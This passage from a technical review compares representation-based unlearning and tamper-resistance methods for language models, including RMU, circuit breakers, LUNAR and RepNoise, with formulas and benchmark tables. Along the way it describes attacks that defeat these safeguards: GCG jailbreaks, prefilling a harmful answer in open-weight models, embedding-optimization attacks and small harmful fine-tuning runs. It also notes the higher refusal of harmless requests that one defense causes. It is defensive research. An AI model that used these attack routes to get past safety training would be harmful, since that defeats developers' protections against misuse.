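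Their argument that a larger $c$ makes the output more random is doubtful because it relies on the variance of $c\,\mathbf{u}$, which grows with $c^2$. Since $\mathbf{u}$ is fixed during training, this variance describes how targets differ between training runs, not how one model's activations vary between questions.

The constant target also helps explain why RMU resists GCG, an automated jailbreak that uses gradients to choose which tokens to change. If the activation stays near $c\,\mathbf{u}$ whatever the tokens are, the gradient is close to zero and gives the attack little guidance. In a small test with one biology and one cybersecurity prompt, Li and colleagues found that GCG could jailbreak the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, while an unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. An attacker who can edit the weights doesn't need such a prompt.

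### Fitting the coefficient to the layer

A value of $c$ that works at one layer may fail at another. Huu-Tien and colleagues kept $c$ at 6.5 and applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at each layer from 3 to 31. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the activations on the forget set started out shorter than 6.5 and grew toward that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, and their length hardly changed.

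The researchers conclude that the forget loss fails to converge when the activation is longer than $c$. They don't fully explain why a shorter target is harder to reach, but the structure of the network suggests a reason. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the three trained layers can easily add the same $c\,\mathbf{u}$ to every dangerous token. To reach the target exactly, the layers would also have to cancel the incoming vector, which is different for each token.

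If the incoming vector has length 2 and is at right angles to $\mathbf{u}$, its squared distance to the target is 4 + 42.25 = 46.25. Adding $c\,\mathbf{u}$ reduces this to 4, or by 91%. If the incoming vector has length 30 instead, the same addition reduces the squared distance from 942.25 to 900, or by 4.5%. Adding $c\,\mathbf{u}$ is the easy part of the task, but here it achieves very little, and a large $\alpha$ discourages the bigger weight changes needed to reduce the remaining distance.

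Adaptive RMU makes the target longer where the original activations are longer. It replaces $c$ with a multiple $\beta$ of the length that the frozen model's activation has for the same text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}^{\text{adaptive}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\big\|h_{\text{updated}}(x_f) - \beta\,\|h_{\text{frozen}}(x_f)\|\,\mathbf{u}\big\|_2^2$$

In the simplified example, the easy addition now removes $\beta^2/(1+\beta^2)$ of the squared distance at any layer. That is 96% for $\beta = 5$, the value the researchers used after trying 2, 3, 5 and 10.

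Compared with RMU, the adaptive version lowered biology accuracy by a further 13.1 points on average at layers 3 to 10 and 15.6 points at layers 11 to 31. The corresponding figures for cybersecurity were 3.6 and 9.6 points. At layer 7, where ordinary RMU already works, the scores were as follows:

| Zephyr-7B, layer 7 | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
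| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

The adaptive version reaches the level of guessing but loses another 1.8 points on MMLU. Its main benefit is probably easier tuning, because a defender comparing layers can reuse one value of $\beta$, although finding that value still requires a search. Ordinary RMU has a similar trade-off. Increasing $c$ aligns the activations more closely with $\mathbf{u}$ and lowers WMDP accuracy further, but a large value also significantly lowers the MMLU score.

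### Fixed and resampled vectors

RMU draws its random vector once, while RepNoise draws new Gaussian samples at every step. *Beyond forgetting* (Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a method of the RMU type resamples its vector. The method, RAd, adds a vector of length $c$ to each token's original activation and uses the sum as the target. On Zephyr-7B, a fixed random vector lowered WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 26.5%, while drawing a new vector at each step lowered it only to 53.1%. The average cosine similarity between the activations before and after training was 0.11 with the fixed vector and 0.98 with resampling, so training with resampling had barely moved the activations.

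The researchers explain that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so successive updates push in unrelated directions and undo one another. The squared distance leads to the same conclusion. For an activation $h$ and a random target $T$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|h - T\|^2 = \|h - \mathbb{E}[T]\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|T - \mathbb{E}[T]\|^2$$

Training can only reduce the first term, so it moves the activation toward the average target. If the random vectors average to zero, RAd's average target is the original activation, so training doesn't push the model to change on average.

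This result does not carry over directly to RMU, whose target leaves out the original activation. If RMU's random vectors averaged to zero, resampling them would push activations toward zero, not back to their original values. But RMU draws each coordinate between 0 and 1, so the vectors do not average to zero. Two such vectors with 4,096 coordinates have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, and the average of many is about 87% as long as a single vector. Resampling would therefore still push activations in a consistent direction. A fixed vector is still the better choice because it gives the model a single point to reach, but RMU probably depends on one less than the failure of resampling in RAd suggests.

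RepNoise can draw new noise at every step because its MMD loss compares the distribution of harmful activations with the distribution of the noise. The noise always comes from the same Gaussian, so the targets do not conflict between steps. The activations also cannot settle at the average of the noise, because collapsing onto a single point would not minimize the MMD. If a defender replaced the MMD with the squared distance to fresh Gaussian noise, the harmful activations would collapse toward zero.

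A variant called random steering vectors shows that WMDP accuracy can be low even when the activations keep their content. Its target, like that of RAd with a random vector, is the original activation plus $c$ times a random direction. In the three-dimensional example, adding (2, 4, 4) moves the two dangerous tokens to (4, 5, 4) and (7, 4, 8), which are as far apart as before. Subtracting the added vector would recover the original activations. Yet in another run on Zephyr-7B, Huu-Tien and colleagues used such a target to bring WMDP accuracy down to 25.6%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.4% to 55.9%. They acknowledge that RAd may mask knowledge without erasing it.

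RepNoise also masks the question to protect it from scrambling, whereas RMU's forget loss scrambles every token of a dangerous text. An RMU model therefore tends to answer a dangerous question with gibberish, while a RepNoise model should refuse. Steering toward a non-random target can make the RMU model's response more coherent. Unlike RepNoise, RMU does not need paired answers or a model that already refuses.

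### Dangerous terms in harmless questions

The forget loss applies to individual tokens, so a single term from the forget set can disturb an otherwise harmless question. Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* by replacing one of the wrong answers in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. The correct answer stayed the same, so the change should have made little difference to a model that knew it.

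Relative to the original model, accuracy fell by 19.0% for RMU, 20.8% for random steering vectors and 30.2% for adaptive RMU. It fell by an average of 43.3% for six variants of unlearning methods that train on the model's outputs. The researchers compare the effect to a backdoor attack, in which a model is trained to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears. The forget loss trains the model to associate terms such as "SARS-CoV-2" with the random vector, and Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects probably do little to teach it when to ignore those terms.

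Accuracy on the altered questions also tends to fall as $c$ or $\beta$ increases. This is another reason to apply RMU at an early layer, since later layers need a longer target vector. It also qualifies the success of adaptive RMU, because the version with the lowest WMDP scores has the largest drop in accuracy on harmless questions.

As a remedy, the researchers propose random noise augmentation. At each step, they add a small amount of fresh Gaussian noise $\delta$, with variance $\nu$, to the frozen model's activation for harmless text. For RMU, the retain loss for one token becomes

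$$\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - (M_{\text{frozen}}(t) + \delta)\|_2^2$$

This recovered 34.2% of the lost accuracy for RMU, 81.7% for adaptive RMU and 83.2% for random steering vectors. If these rates apply to the drops above, the remaining losses are about 12.5%, 5.5% and 3.5%. WMDP accuracy stayed about the same, and on eight other benchmarks no score for these three methods changed by more than 1.4 points. The defender has to tune the amount of noise, since too much lowers accuracy on the altered questions again.

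The theory behind the remedy is less convincing than the measurements. Huu-Tien and colleagues derive an approximate probability that the noise-trained model rejects the disturbance:

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left[\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\nu}}\;\frac{1}{1 + r}\right]$$

Here $\eta$ is the variance of the disturbance that the dangerous term causes, and $r$ is the ratio of the loss gradient's size with the term to its size without it. The probability is 0.35 when $\eta = \nu$ and $r = 1$, and it cannot exceed 0.5.

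The derivation also assumes that the trained model's own activations on harmless text contain the added noise, which does not follow from RMU's training. The noise averages to zero, so it leaves the average target of the retain loss unchanged, by the same calculation that explains why resampling fails in RAd. It does make the gradients noisier, which can affect the optimizer over a run of only 500 steps. This may explain the improvement, but testing it would require a comparison with the same amount of noise added directly to the gradients.

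## Other targets for harmful activations

RepNoise and RMU push harmful activations toward random targets, but the target can also depend on what the model already computes. It can be a direction orthogonal to the original activation, the activation for a harmless concept, or the model's activation when it refuses to answer. Another approach leaves harmful activations alone and makes safe ones harder to change. Most of these methods aim to stop people from extracting harmful text with prompts, and their inventors did not test them against attackers who retrain the model.

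### At right angles to the original

A model that has begun a harmful answer tends to finish it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can exploit this by writing "Here are some tips on how to pick pocket someone" into the model's reply and letting it continue. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to interrupt the model at that point. Their method, representation rerouting, compares the activation $h_{\text{new}}$ of the model in training with the activation $h_{\text{orig}}$ that the original model produces for the same harmful text:

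$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{h_{\text{new}} \cdot h_{\text{orig}}}{\|h_{\text{new}}\|\,\|h_{\text{orig}}\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity. If it is 0.9, the activation has hardly turned and the loss is 0.9. If it is 0, the vectors are at right angles and the loss is 0. The loss is also 0 at −0.3, so training no longer pushes the activation in any direction.

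Without the cutoff at zero, a cosine similarity of −0.3 would count as better than 0, and the best possible result would be −1, the exact opposite of the original activation. That would be a poor target, because the opposite vector contains the same information with the signs reversed. Zero is the natural target because unrelated activations in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles.

However, a loss of zero does not guarantee that the content is gone. For example, the network could group its coordinates into pairs and turn each pair $(a, b)$ into $(-b, a)$. Every activation would then be at right angles to its original, but the distances between activations would be unchanged, and a single matrix could reverse the change. The loss allows this solution, although training is unlikely to find exactly this one.

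Zou and colleagues apply the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and train LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the existing weights, in layers 0 to 20. A retain loss keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rerouting loss starts at a weight of 10 and the retain loss at 0, and both end at 5. Training takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one A100 GPU.

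The average success rate over ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. On Llama-3, the attack that writes the start of the model's answer succeeded in 84.9% of cases before the method was applied and 3.3% after. Scores for conversation and general knowledge hardly changed, but Llama-3 refused more harmless requests, 6.2% compared with 2.2% before. When the method works, the model typically starts a harmful answer and then drifts into meaningless text. The activations often also become much longer, although the loss does not depend on their length.

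The group compared several targets on Llama-3, and the results fit the account of random targets in the previous section. Drawing a new random vector with positive coordinates at every step worked, with an average attack success of 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for rerouting. Drawing new vectors centered on zero failed. RMU's fixed vector also failed to converge, possibly because layer 20 is in the range where RMU's usual target is too short. On Mistral-7B, though, the RMU loss converged and gave a lower attack success than rerouting (2.8% against 7.0%), but also a lower conversation score (7.1 against 7.5). Rerouting's cosine loss is therefore easier to train, but not always the stronger defense.

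Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the model unchanged and stopping generation whenever a small classifier detected harmful activations. On a subset of the tests, this reduced average attack success on Llama-3 to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. A company that runs the model on its own servers might reasonably choose such a monitor, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

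The paper limits its claims to attacks that elicit harmful content in single-turn conversations, and it includes no fine-tuning attack. Its results may be too optimistic even within that scope, since *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reached a 100% success rate by modifying an attack that optimizes the input embeddings directly.

### Concentrating on some coordinates

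RMU changes every coordinate of a dangerous activation, which causes trouble when harmless text relies on the same coordinates. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, propose SRMU, which sets larger targets for the coordinates that dangerous text uses more than harmless text does. Let $v_f$ and $v_r$ be the average activations on the forget set and the retain set. The version that worked best gives each coordinate the importance

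$$I = \log\left(1 + \frac{v_f}{v_r + \varepsilon}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Dividing by the largest value then puts the importances on a scale up to 1. The target is $c\,\mathbf{V} \odot I_{\text{norm}}$, where $\mathbf{V}$ is a random vector of +1s and −1s and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The rest of the loss has the same form as RMU's.

Suppose there are three coordinates, with averages of (4, 1, 1) on dangerous text and (1, 1, 3) on harmless text. The importances are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.29, or 1, 0.43 and 0.18 after scaling. If $\mathbf{V}$ is (1, −1, 1) and $c$ is 6, the target is (6, −2.6, 1.1). Most of the displacement is in the first coordinate, which dangerous text uses most relative to harmless text. Real activations can be negative, and the logarithm is undefined when the ratio is −1 or lower, so an implementation has to handle signs in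 a way the formula omits.

The method is less selective than its name suggests, because the forget loss still pushes unimportant coordinates toward targets near zero rather than their original values. This may not matter much in practice. When Chen and colleagues set the whole target to zero, Zephyr-7B's average WMDP accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 53.9%. As with RMU, adding a vector seems much easier than canceling what is already there.

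To test the method on overlapping data, the researchers replaced Wikipedia with a retain set from the same field as the forget set. The two sets shared 20.8% of their individual words in biology and 27.5% in cybersecurity. The table shows accuracy in percent on Zephyr-7B.

| Method | WMDP average, Wikipedia | MMLU, Wikipedia | WMDP average, same field | MMLU, same field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 58.5 |
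| RMU | 28.4 | 56.9 | 44.8 | 51.9 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.0 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| SRMU | 27.2 | 57.1 | 37.7 | 52.5 |

With Wikipedia as the retain set, SRMU is about as good as the older methods. With overlapping data it does better, but its 37.7% score is still well above guessing, and the model has lost six points on MMLU. The improvement over adaptive RMU comes almost entirely from biology, where accuracy fell to 38.3% with SRMU and 49.3% with adaptive RMU. In cybersecurity the two methods were less than a point apart.

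Chen and colleagues conclude that SRMU needs both the importance map and the vector of positive and negative signs. The evidence for the map is good, because without it MMLU accuracy fell to 51.7% even with Wikipedia as the retain set. The evidence for the signs is weaker. A random direction with coordinates between 0 and 1, as in RMU, came within half a point of the full method on both benchmarks. A vector of all +1s ruined the model, lowering its MMLU score to 28.8%. But that vector points in nearly the same direction as a typical vector of numbers between 0 and 1 and differs from it more in length, which could explain the damage. The paper includes no relearning test.

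### Another concept, or a refusal

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, found that a model may withhold a fact in one format and reveal it in another. Training Llama-3-8B to refuse questions about famous people lowered the probability of the correct answer by 58% on direct questions but only 6% on multiple-choice questions. They reasoned that a defense should act on the concept behind the question, which stays the same across formats. Their method, ROCR (rank-one concept redirection), makes the model process "Stephen King" as if it were another name, such as "Donald Trump", so the edited model answers *The Art of the Deal* when asked for King's first novel.

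ROCR involves no gradient training. It edits the output matrix of one feed-forward block, which receives an input vector $k_f$ when the model reads the last token of the name. From five sentences for each name, the defender computes $k_f$ and the difference $R$ between the average hidden states for the new and old concepts. The aim is to add $R$ to the block's output for $k_f$ while changing other outputs as little as possible. For the second part, a matrix $P$ removes from $k_f$ whatever it has in common with inputs collected from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. The published solution simplifies to

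$$\Delta W = \frac{R\,(P k_f)^\top}{1 + \|P k_f\|^2}$$

The edited block therefore moves the output by a fraction $\|Pk_f\|^2/(1+\|Pk_f\|^2)$ of $R$. If the squared length of $Pk_f$ is 9, the output moves 90% of the way to the new concept. If the name's input vector lies entirely within the protected directions, $Pk_f$ is zero and the output doesn't change. The calculation takes 21 seconds per concept, after a longer one-time computation of $P$ for each model.

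On Llama-3-8B, the average probability of a correct answer about the person fell from 46.1% to 13.1% on direct questions, and from 71.5% to 54.0% on multiple-choice questions. This is the best result among the methods compared, but the correct multiple-choice option still gets more than half the probability on average, so the defense still depends somewhat on the question format. Answers about other people lost at most 7.8% of their probability.

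Ye and colleagues also tried redirecting the name to Gaussian noise of the same length as the original activation, which worked slightly less well than redirecting it to a real concept. They suggest that noise only blocks the old knowledge, while a real concept also brings up competing answers. A vector they optimized to trigger refusals sometimes did better than the standard method, but its effect varied more between question formats. The edit worked best at an early layer, but not the earliest one, because the model may not yet have assembled the concept there.

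This result is a reason to prefer meaningful targets when the model only has to resist ordinary questions. Ye and colleagues set out to do only that, and they assume an adversary who cannot see the weights. Their edit changes how the model recognizes a name but leaves the information about the person in later layers, so someone with the weights might not need much training to reconnect the two. Hazardous biology would also be much harder to target than a name, because it has no single phrase to redirect.

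Redirecting to a refusal has the advantage that the model can explain itself. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, compute the average activation on prompts that the model declines to answer and subtract the average activation on the forget set:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{ref}}} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x \in D_f} a(x)$$

LUNAR trains the model to shift each forget-set activation $a(x)$ to $a(x) + r$ and to keep retain-set activations the same. The reference prompts $D_{\text{ref}}$ can be harmful requests, which a safety-trained model refuses, or questions about invented countries and creatures, to which it replies that it does not know. LUNAR usually trains only the output matrix of one feed-forward block. To choose the layer, the defender generates answers and picks the layer whose answers most resemble a statement that the model lacks the information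 and least resemble an irrelevant excuse, such as that the question is dangerous.

The main tests used invented contracts that the researchers had first taught the models. After LUNAR, Llama-2-7B replied that it could not determine a contract's effective date, whereas after other methods it often gave a wrong date. The researchers also measured forgetting and retention together as a distance from the ideal result, which was 7.8 for LUNAR and 22.8 for the next-best method.

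Like the random steering vectors described earlier, this target only shifts the activations, so an attacker who knows $r$ could try to subtract it. Shen and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B and recovered no words of the forgotten answers. They think the training never reaches the target exactly, so subtracting $r$ doesn't restore the original activation. Skipping the edited layers raised the share of the correct answers' words that the model produced from 0.7% to 11.7%, and rounding the weights to 4 bits raised it to 16.7%. These tests are useful for open-weight models, but none involves further training. Because LUNAR relies on the model's tendency to decline to answer, harmful fine-tuning could probably undo it.

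### Protecting the safe activations

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) considers a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data. Some of the data is harmful, but the company controls the training. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on such data shifted the model's activations for the safe answers it had learned earlier, and that the shift grew with the share of harmful examples. They call this shift harmful embedding drift and suspect that it causes the loss of safety, although the evidence is mainly that the two rise together.

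Vaccine prepares the model for this drift during safety training. At each step it finds the small disturbance $\epsilon$ to the activations that would most increase the loss on the safe answers, and then trains the weights $w$ to give those answers anyway:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(w, \epsilon), \qquad \epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}}{\sqrt{\sum_k \|\nabla_{e_k}\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}\|^2}}$$

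Here $e_l$ is the activation at layer $l$, and $\rho$ limits the total size of the disturbance. If a network has two layers with gradients of length 3 and 4, and $\rho$ is 2, the disturbances have lengths 1.2 and 1.6, so the layer where a disturbance does more harm gets the larger disturbance. Each step needs two passes through the network, which roughly doubles the training time. *Vaccine* reports little extra memory use, but *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) describes it as significant and studies disturbing only selected layers.

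Vaccine trains the model on harmful questions paired with safe answers. The defender therefore needs no harmful answers, but the loss does nothing to the activations those answers would produce. When 10% of a customer's 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers to 48.2% of test questions after Vaccine, compared with 55.2% after ordinary safety training. At 20% harmful examples, the rates were 56.6% and 60.0%. The protection is modest and shrinks as the share of harmful examples grows, which suggests that Vaccine would do little to protect released weights, since an attacker can fine-tune them on harmful examples alone.

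Random noise was a poor substitute for the calculated disturbance. With Gaussian noise of variance 0.005, the model gave 56.0% unsafe answers and was 73.8% accurate on the customer's task, which was to classify reviews as positive or negative. With a calculated disturbance of $\rho = 2$, it gave 49.0% unsafe answers and was 93.6% accurate. Much stronger noise lowered the unsafe answers to 16.6%, but accuracy on the two-way task fell to 46.6%, so the noise had mostly broken the model.

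The table compares these methods with RepNoise and RMU.

| Method | Target for harmful activations | Layers changed | Data needed | Built to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | Gaussian noise | All | Harmful questions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer | Harmful fine-tuning |
| RMU | One random vector | Three early layers | Documents on dangerous subjects; Wikipedia | Questions about hazardous knowledge |
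| Representation rerouting | Anything at right angles to the original, or beyond | Adapters in layers 0–20 | Harmful answers; ordinary conversations and refusals | Adversarial prompts and attacks on activations |
| SRMU | Random signs, weighted by importance | One feed-forward layer | Dangerous and harmless documents, which may overlap | Questions about hazardous knowledge |
| ROCR | Another concept | One feed-forward matrix | Five sentences per concept; Wikipedia once per model | Plain questions in different formats |
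| LUNAR | The original, shifted toward a refusal or "don't know" | One to three feed-forward matrices | Questions to forget and to keep; prompts the model declines | Questions, and tampering without retraining |
| Vaccine | None | Adapters in the attention blocks | Harmful questions with safe answers | Harmful examples in a customer's data |

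## Choosing the harmful data, and what happens outside it

RepNoise works best when the attacker's examples resemble the defender's. Theorem 1 concerns a single dataset, so it gives no reason to expect protection against different data, and the experiments show that even a modest change in the attacker's data can defeat the defense. RMU also leaves subjects outside its forget set largely untouched, but it removes some useful knowledge because the dangerous documents in that set have much in common with ordinary science.

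### Where the pairs come from

Rosati and colleagues built their main dataset by keeping only the unsafe BeaverTails questions with unsafe answers. RepNoise also needs a safe answer to each question, so they had Llama-2-7B-chat write one and used their harmfulness classifier to check that it was safe. This produced 18,106 pairs.

The second dataset is much smaller, with 351 pairs. It is based on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to lead to abusive continuations. One opening is about people who care too much what their family thinks of their career. The toxic continuation insults them, and the harmless one, again written by Llama-2-7B-chat, reminds them that their career is their own.

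The safe answers come from the model being defended, so the stability term mostly trains it to keep doing what it already does. A base model hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the term has no refusals to preserve. This may be one reason the defense worked poorly on the base version of Llama-2-7B, as mentioned earlier. Attacks with only 1,000 examples raised the defended base model's harmfulness score to 0.69 and 0.73 at learning rates of $6\times10^{-5}$ and $8\times10^{-5}$, compared with 0.73 and 0.74 without the defense.

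In the paper's main attack tables, the attacker trains on the same examples as the defender. The authors call this the best case for the defense. Some overlap was unavoidable with 10,000 examples on each side, because separate sets would require 20,000 pairs, more than were available. The authors used separate examples when they varied the size of the defense set and when they withheld categories of harm. They always measured harmfulness on questions that the attack had not used.

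### How many pairs

The table gives the full results for the smaller defense sets mentioned earlier, as harmfulness scores after each attack.

| Attack | No defense | 1,000 pairs | 2,500 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 examples | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 examples | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $6\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
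| $6\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 examples | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 examples | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 examples | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement comes between 1,000 and 2,500 pairs. The last column is irregular. Its scores of 0.00 may reflect lost fluency, and its 0.4 is strange because a stronger attack at the same learning rate gave a lower score. The 0.4 is the only entry with one decimal place, so it could be a misprint for 0.04. In another experiment, a defense with 5,000 pairs scored 0.10 after an attack at that learning rate with 5,000 new examples. Repeating the run would show whether the 0.4 is correct, but the paper reports only one run per cell.

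These numbers don't establish a general minimum. On the toxic text, 351 pairs were enough to keep the score at or below 0.07 after every attack, although the attacker used the same 351 examples and the defense made four passes over them with a much larger $\beta$. BeaverTails covers many more kinds of harm, so it probably needs more examples.

### New categories from the same source

To test generalization, Rosati and colleagues withheld five categories from the defense: crime, privacy violations, toxic language, violence and sexually explicit content. They then attacked the model with 1,000 examples from each. At the two higher learning rates, the undefended model scored between 0.74 and 0.81. The defended model scored between 0.09 and 0.14 on four of the categories and 0.00 on sexually explicit content.

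In another experiment, the defense used 5,000 randomly chosen examples and the attack used 5,000 others. The defended model scored 0.08, 0.12 and 0.10 at the three learning rates, about the same as when both sides used the same examples. This suggests that the defense does not depend on having seen the attacker's exact sentences. However, BeaverTails contains several entries for many of its question-answer pairs, and the paper does not mention removing repeats, so some of the attack examples may have been copies of ones used for the defense.

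The withheld categories also resemble the training categories more than their names suggest. All the questions come from the same source, and one model wrote all the answers, so an answer about burglary would be similar in length, tone and layout to one about blackmail. RepNoise may disrupt this style of answer as much as the harmful content. The authors acknowledge that these attacks are still within the distribution that the defender has seen.

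### A different kind of text

A defense built from harmful questions and answers gave almost no protection against training on toxic continuations. The scores for toxic text in the following table come from Perspective, a tool for detecting abusive comments, so they are not directly comparable with the BeaverTails scores.

| Defense data | Attack data | $3\times10^{-5}$ | $6\times10^{-5}$ | $8\times10^{-5}$ |
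|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Toxic text | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Toxic text | Toxic text | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| BeaverTails | Toxic text | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| None | BeaverTails | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Toxic text | BeaverTails | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

Against the weakest toxic attack, the model defended with BeaverTails did worse than the undefended one, scoring 0.63 compared with 0.40. At the higher learning rates it did slightly better. With one run per setting, it is hard to say whether the defense makes weak attacks of this kind easier, but it doesn't stop them.

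The transfer in the other direction is better. A defense built from 351 toxic continuations stopped the weakest BeaverTails attack and reduced the effect of the next one, but made little difference at $8\times10^{-5}$. The better transfer could come from the toxic text or from the settings, which also differed between the two defenses. The defense built from toxic text used the larger $\beta$ and more passes over the data, which might have disrupted the model more broadly. The researchers would have to run both datasets with the same settings to separate the two explanations, which is difficult because RepNoise is so sensitive to them.

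The poor transfer is a serious limitation for anyone releasing a model, because the attacker chooses the data after the defender has finished. Rosati and colleagues don't consider it surprising or a major limitation, because neural networks often do badly outside their training domain.

### A smaller change

A more realistic test used HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful questions from Qi and colleagues. The questions resemble those in BeaverTails but differ in source and format, and they include some new categories, such as malware.

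HEx-PHI has no answers, so the RepNoise team produced them. They used the original Llama-2-7B-chat to generate the refusals and a copy they had fine-tuned to be harmful to generate the unsafe answers, then checked both sets by hand. The attack trained on 100 of these examples for 25 passes in batches of 64, or about 50 training steps.

The model defended with BeaverTails scored 0.74 after this attack, but only 0.06 when the attacker used 100 BeaverTails examples instead. The authors conclude that RepNoise works only when the defense data come from the attacker's domain.

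The comparison is less informative than it looks, because the undefended model also reached only 0.06 in the paper's earlier test with 100 BeaverTails examples. If the settings were the same in both tests, the BeaverTails attack was too weak to need a defense. The paper gives no score for an undefended model after the HEx-PHI attack, so part of the difference could come from HEx-PHI being more effective training data. This is plausible because a version of Llama wrote the unsafe answers, and a model probably needs less training to reproduce text that resembles its own. The test does show that about 50 steps on 100 examples were enough to defeat the defense.

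The researchers then extended the defense with the 230 remaining HEx-PHI examples, and the score after the attack fell to 0.01. This suggests that a defender can close a gap with a fairly small amount of the right data. But the researchers also raised the defense's learning rate fifteenfold, from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $3\times10^{-4}$. Doubling the learning rate had ruined the defense in the main experiments, so the new data may not be the only reason for the improvement. The score could also be low because the training damaged the model, and the paper does not report the model's fluency after this test.

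### The documents behind RMU

RMU's forget sets are the research papers and GitHub material described earlier. Li and colleagues collected the GitHub material by searching for terms such as "fuzzing tutorial", "firewall bypass" and "network tunneling". Many results mentioned these subjects only in passing, so the researchers had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, rate each passage from 0 to 10. They kept passages that scored at least 9, which required enough detail and clear enough instructions for someone to carry out an attack.

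The Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* download page lists about 24,500 rows in the biology forget set and 1,000 in the cybersecurity forget set. RMU may need only a small part of the biology set. The reproduction described earlier ran for 500 training steps with four texts each, so if half the steps were on biology, it used about 1,000 biology texts.

Access to the biology set is restricted. Applicants have to complete a form, CAIS and SecureBio's *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, in which they give their name, their institutions and everyone else who may see the data. They also agree not to pass it on to anyone else without permission. (SecureBio is a biosecurity organization that helped to develop the benchmark.)

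Li and colleagues argue that a collection of sensitive information would itself help attackers, so they removed every benchmark question that an expert flagged, had two further experts check each biology and chemistry question, and obtained legal advice on United States export controls. Their stated reasons for withholding material concern the benchmark questions, but similar concerns probably explain the restrictions on the forget set. The individual papers are in a public database, but specialists selected them for their relevance to biological weapons, so the collection could save an attacker a lot of searching.

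Results from Li and colleagues' earlier method, CUT, show how far the effects of unlearning with these documents extend. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after unlearning biology and cybersecurity. All rows except the first are from MMLU.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP chemistry | 44.2 → 40.5 | 54.4 → 50.2 |
| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
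| College computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| All MMLU subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

The models kept most of their hazardous chemistry knowledge, which the forget set did not cover. Within biology, the method generalized well to the unpublished questions mentioned earlier. RepNoise similarly covered new examples from the same field well but gave little protection outside it.

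### When the forget set overlaps with useful science

The losses in virology and computer security are the opposite error. MMLU's virology questions are introductory, but after unlearning, Zephyr-7B did no better on them than guessing. A developer who looked only at the overall MMLU score could easily miss this, because the test covers 57 subjects. If all counted equally, a 29.5-point drop in virology would lower the average by about half a point.

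Li and colleagues also tried to remove harmless subjects from Zephyr-7B, using textbooks as the forget set. Removing law lowered accuracy on the law questions from 56.7% to 22.9%, but accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, also fell from 71.3% to 32.4%. Removing economics lowered accuracy on econometrics from 45.6% to 36.8%. Removing physics was much more selective, lowering accuracy from 38.8% to 22.2% in physics but only from 34.6% to 33.5% in mathematics.

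The choice of text may explain some of this difference. The researchers removed most of the equations and exercises from the textbooks, so the physics forget set contained little mathematics, but a law textbook is bound to discuss the ideas that a jurisprudence exam tests. The mathematics score also started less than ten points above guessing, so it had less room to fall.

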